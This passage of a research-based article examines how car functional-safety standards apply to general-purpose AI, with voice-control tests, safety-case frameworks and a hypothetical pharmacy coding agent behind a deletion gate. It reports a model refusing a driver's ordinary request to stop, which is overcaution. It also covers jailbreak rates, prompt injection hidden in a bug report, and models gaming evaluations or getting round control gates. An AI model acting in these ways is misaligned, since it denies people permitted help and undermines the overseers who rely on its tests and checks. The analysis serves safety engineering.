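A study of the effect of conformity would need two fleets with the same function, on similar roads, developed to different standards. If one fleet had injury crashes at Waymo's recent rate, about 0.67 per million miles, and the other had a rate 20% lower, each fleet would have to drive about 520 million miles to give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

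Tracking more frequent events, such as near misses, could help researchers compare fleets sooner, provided that a fleet with fewer of these warning signs also turns out to have fewer injuries. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which include both crashes and warning signs. Researchers used a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision had an AUROC of 0.832.

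Regulation could make the comparison harder, because once every new automated vehicle in a market needs an approved safety case, there will be no new unapproved vehicles to compare against. It could also make the comparison easier, because countries will introduce the UN rules at different times, and researchers could compare crash rates before and after each date. They would still have to separate the effect of the rules from that of improvements in sensors and software over the same period.

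## 2023 to 2026: what carries over to general-purpose AI

Carmakers already use large language models for conversation in the car, and some plan to use them for driving. A model that passes commands to the steering or brakes has to be as safe as a pedestrian detector, even though its developers did not design it for cars. It is therefore a direct test of how well the automotive approach works for general-purpose AI.

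### Thirty spoken commands

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Whisper, a speech recogniser, turns the driver's words into text, and a language model then picks a script that makes the car stop, change lanes or adjust its speed. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park, and repeated this with four models. They compared each script the model picked with the one a simple keyword rule picked.

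| Model | Agreement with the rule | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63% | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

The delays are the clearest result. At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 m in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 km in 105 seconds. The researchers abandoned a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. Both Gemini models reason at length before they answer, which helps with many tasks but makes them unsuitable for this one.

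The agreement figures are less informative, because the keyword rule is not a reliable standard of correctness. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule moved the car into the left lane, and all four models were counted as agreeing because they did the same. When the driver said that the vehicle in front was "weird", the rule changed lanes. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed, which may well be safer, but this counted as a disagreement. With only 30 commands, the gap between 57% and 70% could easily be chance. The researchers also spoke the commands afresh for each model instead of using a single recording, so Whisper made different mistakes each time and the models did not all receive the same input.

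In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models stopped the car. One refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%, and the developers have since replaced all four models. Feakins and colleagues present the refusal only as proof that such a failure can happen. That is enough for a hazard analysis, because engineers can now treat the refusal as a known hazardous scenario.

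In another failure, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but Whisper returned an empty transcript in the Claude run, and the model issued a command to change to the left lane. A simpler remedy, a programmed check that blocks any action without a transcript, would have prevented this. Engineers could write that check without knowing anything about the model.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

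Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment. As they quote it, ISO/PAS 8800 defines this as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". The document covers the subject in a few short sections. The researchers looked at what its suggested methods would mean for a language model:

| Suggested method | Application to a language model | Difficulty |
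|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Look for harmful behaviour in the model or in the car | Needs separate tests for the model and for its use |
| Ethical framework | Argue that the use is ethically acceptable | Does not change what the model does |
| Value specification | Write instructions for the model in plain language | Untested where safety depends on it |
| Reward modelling | Train the model further on people's judgements | Expensive, and usually the developer's job |
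| Robustness testing | Vary the input and compare the answers | Needs a well-defined task |

They then drafted a safety argument about delayed steering. One branch covered slow responses, which fall under SOTIF, and the other covered misaligned responses, which fall under ISO/PAS 8800. Both branches remained incomplete. In the second, they could not say how a monitor would recognise a misaligned command, and their tests suggested that a carmaker would have to thoroughly fine-tune a model (train it further for this use).

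The refusal also shows that the two halves of the definition can conflict. Developers train chat models to decline requests that seem harmful. This training serves human values in general, but this driver just wanted the car to stop.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that value alignment is a kind of system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm that can result even when the system does it. For example, a system requirement might be that an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not force other road users to brake or swerve at more than 2 m/s².

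On this view, engineers can deal with the refusal without settling what human values are. A car that ignores a request to stop is a hazard, so they can require it to respond to every such request within a set time. They could even send the word "stop" to a programmed function that bypasses the language model and finds a safe place to stop. This works for hazards that someone can name in advance, but it would not help with unwanted behaviour that nobody has anticipated, which alignment researchers worry about most.

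### Upstream developers and downstream deployers

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why a bought model fits the standards so poorly. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream", meaning that it assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people, but for the same robot in a factory, the most important measure may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. Safety work on general-purpose models is mostly "upstream". Google DeepMind and OpenAI test models for capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, before anyone knows where the models will be used.

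The automotive method assumes that one organisation, or a chain of suppliers under contract, controls the data, the training and the tests. A language model is trained on text collected across the web without regard to any car's safety requirements, although under clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 those requirements should shape the data collection. A carmaker that buys access to the model usually cannot inspect its data or weights. It can choose among models, give the model instructions, sometimes fine-tune it, and control the software around it.

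ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a part without knowing the final vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues compare this to the tests that AI developers run on their models, but they have found the approach difficult even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. The engineers had to analyse every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back.

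Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so invalidates earlier proofs and tests, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and others in which even harmless-looking training data had unintended effects. A deployer who fine-tunes a model therefore cannot keep relying on the developer's safety tests.

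McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. In published tests, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks") had success rates in the tens of percent, whereas a safety engineer might aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations. They add that the significance of the jailbreak rate depends on how the model is used, because a jailbroken model that can only choose among a few approved scripts can do much less damage than one with full control of a car.

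McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream developers publish "deviation classes", or general ways in which models go wrong. One is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in training. Downstream engineers would then work out what each class means for their product. For a car trained in France and sold in Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. The researchers describe the idea as speculative and have not tested it.

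### Operating domains, hazards and ratings

An operational design domain (ODD) needs a boundary that people can describe and, ideally, the system can recognise. Khlaaf was the first of these researchers to adapt the idea to general-purpose models. Her version describes a use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem arises, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than "generic" aircraft.

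Her categories resemble a checklist for hazard analysis more than the boundary of a driving system. A motorway assistant can check its position and remain off on a country road, but a tutoring chatbot cannot easily detect whether a user is a pupil with homework or an adult asking for medical advice. The ODD therefore carries over well as a limit on what a company deploys, but less well as a condition the model can check.

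To analyse hazards, engineers need to know the function and its setting. Khlaaf gives three worked entries, including one for a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because its training data lacked examples. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a broader search for serious hazards beyond the few already widely discussed. The search starts from a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (what it can act on), and the areas of life it could affect.

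Khlaaf warns against methods from hardware safety, such as failure mode and effects analysis, because they assume that parts fail at random and at known rates. A model's failures are systematic and come from its design and data. The Qualcomm engineers listed failure mode and effects analysis among the methods suitable for ISO/PAS 8800. The two positions are compatible if engineers use the method only to work out what a wrong output would lead to, without assigning a failure rate.

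The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability carry over less well. Khlaaf's scheme multiplies severity by likelihood and has no separate rating for controllability. In one example, she rates the severity of biased text from a language model as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in 1,000 and one in 10, a hundredfold range. Her three worked entries omit the resulting risk ratings, and she treats how to determine likelihoods as beyond the scope of her paper.

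### Unknown scenarios, data and monitoring

Red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, is much like SOTIF's search for unknown hazards, although nobody appears to have explicitly applied SOTIF's four areas to a general-purpose model. The British and American AI safety institutes red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American team found that jailbreaks could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests, which turned an unknown hazard into a known one. As with cars, such a search cannot show how many hazards remain. Scenarios are also harder to define for a chatbot than for a car, because rewording a request may change the answer.

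Deployers can apply dataset requirements to the fine-tuning examples, retrieved documents and test cases they control, but not to the developer's training data. For Talk2Drive, they could require recordings with regional accents, road noise and half-finished sentences.

Monitors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs need a record of familiar inputs to compare against. Ullrich and colleagues describe these monitors as a way to check, during operation, the assumptions that developers built into the training data. A deployer without access to that data lacks such a record, and even with access, almost any sentence would resemble something in text drawn from the web. The deployer could instead compare each request with the requests it tested, and send unusual ones to a person. This would measure how far use has drifted from the tests, though, as in driving, novelty is not the same as danger.

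Field monitoring is easier for online models than for cars, because a company can log a model's every request and action, while a car may miss a pedestrian without anyone noticing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends connecting logs, red teaming and escalation to humans across the whole system, because a failure at one stage can spread to the next. ISO/PAS 8800 requires new approval for a modified AI system. A deployer can meet this requirement only if it can keep an old version running or is notified when the developer changes the model.

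### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Researchers have done the most work on assurance arguments, usually under the name of safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted arguments about advanced AI into four types:

- Inability: the model cannot cause a catastrophe.
- Control: measures around the model would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
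- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

The paper rates sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected the first safety cases to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, an argument that fails once the model becomes capable enough. In cars, by contrast, a more capable pedestrian detector makes the safety argument easier. McDermid and colleagues see a different problem with deference, where the safety case relies on an AI adviser's judgement. If the adviser and the model learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes, just as heavy spray can blind two sensors at once.

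*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines upstream and downstream work in a single structure. It links four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system, models trained for a single purpose, and general-purpose models. The argument for single-purpose models uses AMLAS. The argument for general-purpose models has to show, for each capability, that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues propose that developers test upstream for behaviours that are worrying in any deployment, such as hiding abilities during tests, and assess the safety risk once the deployment is known. They illustrate parts of the structure with examples and call urgently for case studies of real systems.

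Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would place less trust in the model. They argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a component that people do not understand, so engineers should surround it with simpler guards that they can analyse, as in Koopman and Wagner's monitor/actuator pair. Some guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and dividing the ODD into very small, well-described "micro-ODDs" is one way to make those guards easier to trust.

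By 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the research behind this practice for focusing on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, not because it passes its final tests. The paper argues that safety cases for AI should also cover earlier decisions, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons.

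They also object to a proposal that a red team should write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected such documents. Habli had been more favourable a year earlier, when he, McDermid and Jia saw considerable merit in the same proposal for uncertain technology. Safety-case practice is evidently not settled, even among people who want AI developers to learn from it.

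Safety cases also lack strong evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without robust studies. The review of the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Most of the proposals for connecting car safety with general-purpose AI come from one group at the University of York, which developed AMLAS. Its researchers know the methods well but have an interest in their wider use.

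| Tool | What it needs | Who has tried it on general-purpose AI | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | A boundary that people can describe | Khlaaf | Useful for limiting a deployment |
| Hazard analysis | A function in a known setting | Khlaaf; McDermid and colleagues | Worked entries and proposals, without a test of either |
| Severity, exposure and controllability | Known situations, and people who can react | Khlaaf, with severity and likelihood | Likelihood left open |
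| Four areas | Scenarios that testers can describe and repeat | Red teams, in effect | Finds hazards but cannot size the unknown |
| Dataset requirements | Control of the data | Feakins and colleagues examined the obstacles | Possible for the deployer's own data |
| OOD monitors | A reference for familiar inputs | Feakins and colleagues considered monitoring | No working monitor |
| Field monitoring | Logs and a stable model version | AI developers | Carries over well |
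| Assurance arguments | A clear claim and evidence for it | Habli and colleagues; AI developers | Templates and early cases |

### A coding agent with write access

A hypothetical example shows how these tools work together. A pharmacy chain uses a coding agent to fix faults in its software. The agent is built on a vendor's language model and can edit programs, run commands and change the database of prescriptions and allergies.

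The engineers start with a function, "remove outdated test records", and apply the guideword "more than intended". The resulting hazard is that the agent deletes real patients' allergy records. A pharmacist may then dispense a drug that kills a patient.

Next they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The agent cannot reliably tell the test database from the live one, and nobody has specified which records it must never touch. The trigger could be a settings file where an employee has copied the address of the live database. This is effectively a SOTIF problem, because nothing is broken and the agent follows its instructions.

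The engineers then restrict the function. The agent works on a copy of the database and has no permission to delete live records. When a task requires such a deletion, a programmed gate holds the command until an employee approves it. The gate is separate from the model, so it works regardless of the model's behavior. An instruction to "be careful with live data" would work only if the model followed it, and Feakins and colleagues quote a comparison of such plain-language safeguards to a fox guarding a henhouse.

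Finally, the engineers plan the monitoring. The system logs every command, and an employee reviews each one the gate stops, because it may reveal a trigger nobody had listed. If the developer changes the model or a manager gives the agent new permissions, the engineers repeat the analysis before the agent continues.

The method has produced sensible measures up to this point, but the ratings cause trouble:

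- **Severity** depends on the company. In a pharmacy, a deletion can kill and rates S3. In an online shoe shop it would only cost money, which ISO 26262 does not count as harm.
- **Exposure** has no obvious unit. ISO 26262 can use the share of driving time. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent and one of them is always working on the database, the situation takes up 2% of each copy's time but all of the company's.
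- **Controllability** leaves out recovery. Nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second, which suggests C3. But a company with a good backup may restore the records before any patient comes to harm, and the scale was not made to reward this.

An ASIL calculated from these ratings would look more precise than it is. It would also require software methods that engineers can apply to the gate but not to the model. Engineers could still use the severity rating to decide how thoroughly to develop and test the gate.

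Estimating how often all the safeguards fail together is more informative. Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous deletion once in 10,000 tasks. The gate misses 1% of these attempts, for example when the deletion is hidden in a long script, and a second language model that reviews the scripts misses 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the miss rates of the layers and holds only if they fail independently. By this formula, 0.1% of attempts get through, or one per 10 million tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, one dangerous deletion would get through every 27 years.

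The layers may well not be independent, because a script that confuses the gate may also confuse the reviewer. If the reviewer misses half of the deletions that pass the gate, one gets through every two million tasks, or every five and a half years. Engineers can test the layers much more cheaply than they can test a car, because they can stage deletions on a copy of the system. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 staged deletions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% get through. This result is reliable only to the extent that the staged deletions represent real ones.

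### Open-ended tasks, misuse and missing statistics

The example works because the pharmacy chose a narrow task. Critics can fairly object that people buy general-purpose models so that they don't have to choose one. Nobody can list the functions of an assistant that accepts any request, and a hazard analysis requires that list.

One reply is to make a smaller claim. A company can argue that a particular agent, with particular permissions, is acceptably safe in the company's own systems, rather than that a model is safe. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes the same point when it criticises a shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Narrowing the claim is the most useful lesson from car safety, because engineers can analyse a specific claim and an assessor can reject it.

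Its drawback is that the company has to turn down some uses, or repeat the work for each. Many narrow safety claims also do not show that the model as a whole is safe. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single flaw can affect them all at once. McDermid and colleagues give the example of booking systems for every kind of transport failing together. They suggest that national AI regulators watch for such shared risks, while each industry's regulators assess individual uses.

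Deliberate misuse is harder to accommodate, because SOTIF excludes attacks, while the upstream frameworks are largely about people who want to cause harm. In the pharmacy example, an attacker could hide an instruction to delete records in a bug report, and the gate would block the command just as it would if the model had issued it by mistake. Habli and colleagues therefore want safety and security work to be more closely integrated. But the car standards offer little help when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the text itself is the danger and there is no later action to block.

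Many of the harms also lack accident statistics. SOTIF's braking example starts from a count of rear-end collisions. No such record exists for catastrophes caused with the help of AI, and collecting one would mean letting them happen. For ordinary harms, companies can collect their own figures. The pharmacy could compare the agent's mistakes with those its programmers make, which would apply the GAMAB principle to software work.

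For the most serious harms, McDermid and colleagues suggest counting how often a safeguard has to act. Several safeguards must fail before anyone is hurt, so this gives engineers a more frequent event to measure. However, they can't credibly estimate how likely a catastrophe is from this count unless they also know how often the safeguards fail together.

Finally, a language model, unlike a detector, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. McDermid and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could learn to "game" its evaluation. The agent in the example might therefore attempt fewer deletions during tests than in real work, which would make the figure of one in 10,000 too low. The gate would still stop most of the attempted deletions, so a safety argument should depend as little as possible on the model's good behaviour in tests. The gate offers less protection against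 a model that can find ways around it.

### The route through general standards

Standards bodies are also extending functional safety to AI outside cars through IEC 61508, the standard on which ISO 26262 is based. In January 2024, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published Technical Report 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

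Its table of contents closely follows the debates in the car industry. One heading is "Non-existence of an a priori specification", the objection Spanfelner raised in 2012. Others cover the link between data distributions and hazard analysis, supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and feedback from incidents. An annex of about 13 pages examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

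A technical report only provides information, but the same committee is now writing requirements in a series called ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published since.

BSI states that the requirements apply to all types of AI technology unless they say otherwise, and that they include specific details on machine learning. A language model in a safety function would therefore fall within their scope. According to the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, companies should use the document together with existing functional-safety standards. The series could thus extend the approach to factories and other industries, but it would not cover a chatbot that gives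 medical advice, which performs no safety function in this sense. The successor to ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO's car committee considered in March 2026, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, would not have covered such a chatbot either, because it would have applied only to road vehicles.

Any influence of car standards on guidance for general-purpose models seems to be indirect so far. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report that two international documents, the *Singapore Consensus* and the *International AI Safety Report*, take their definition of a safety case from Clymer and Buhl. Buhl and colleagues list autonomous vehicles, nuclear power and aviation among the industries that use safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale, so it did not begin with cars. The two documents' definition does not include the parts that the car industry developed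 for trained models, such as triggering conditions and the dataset life cycle.
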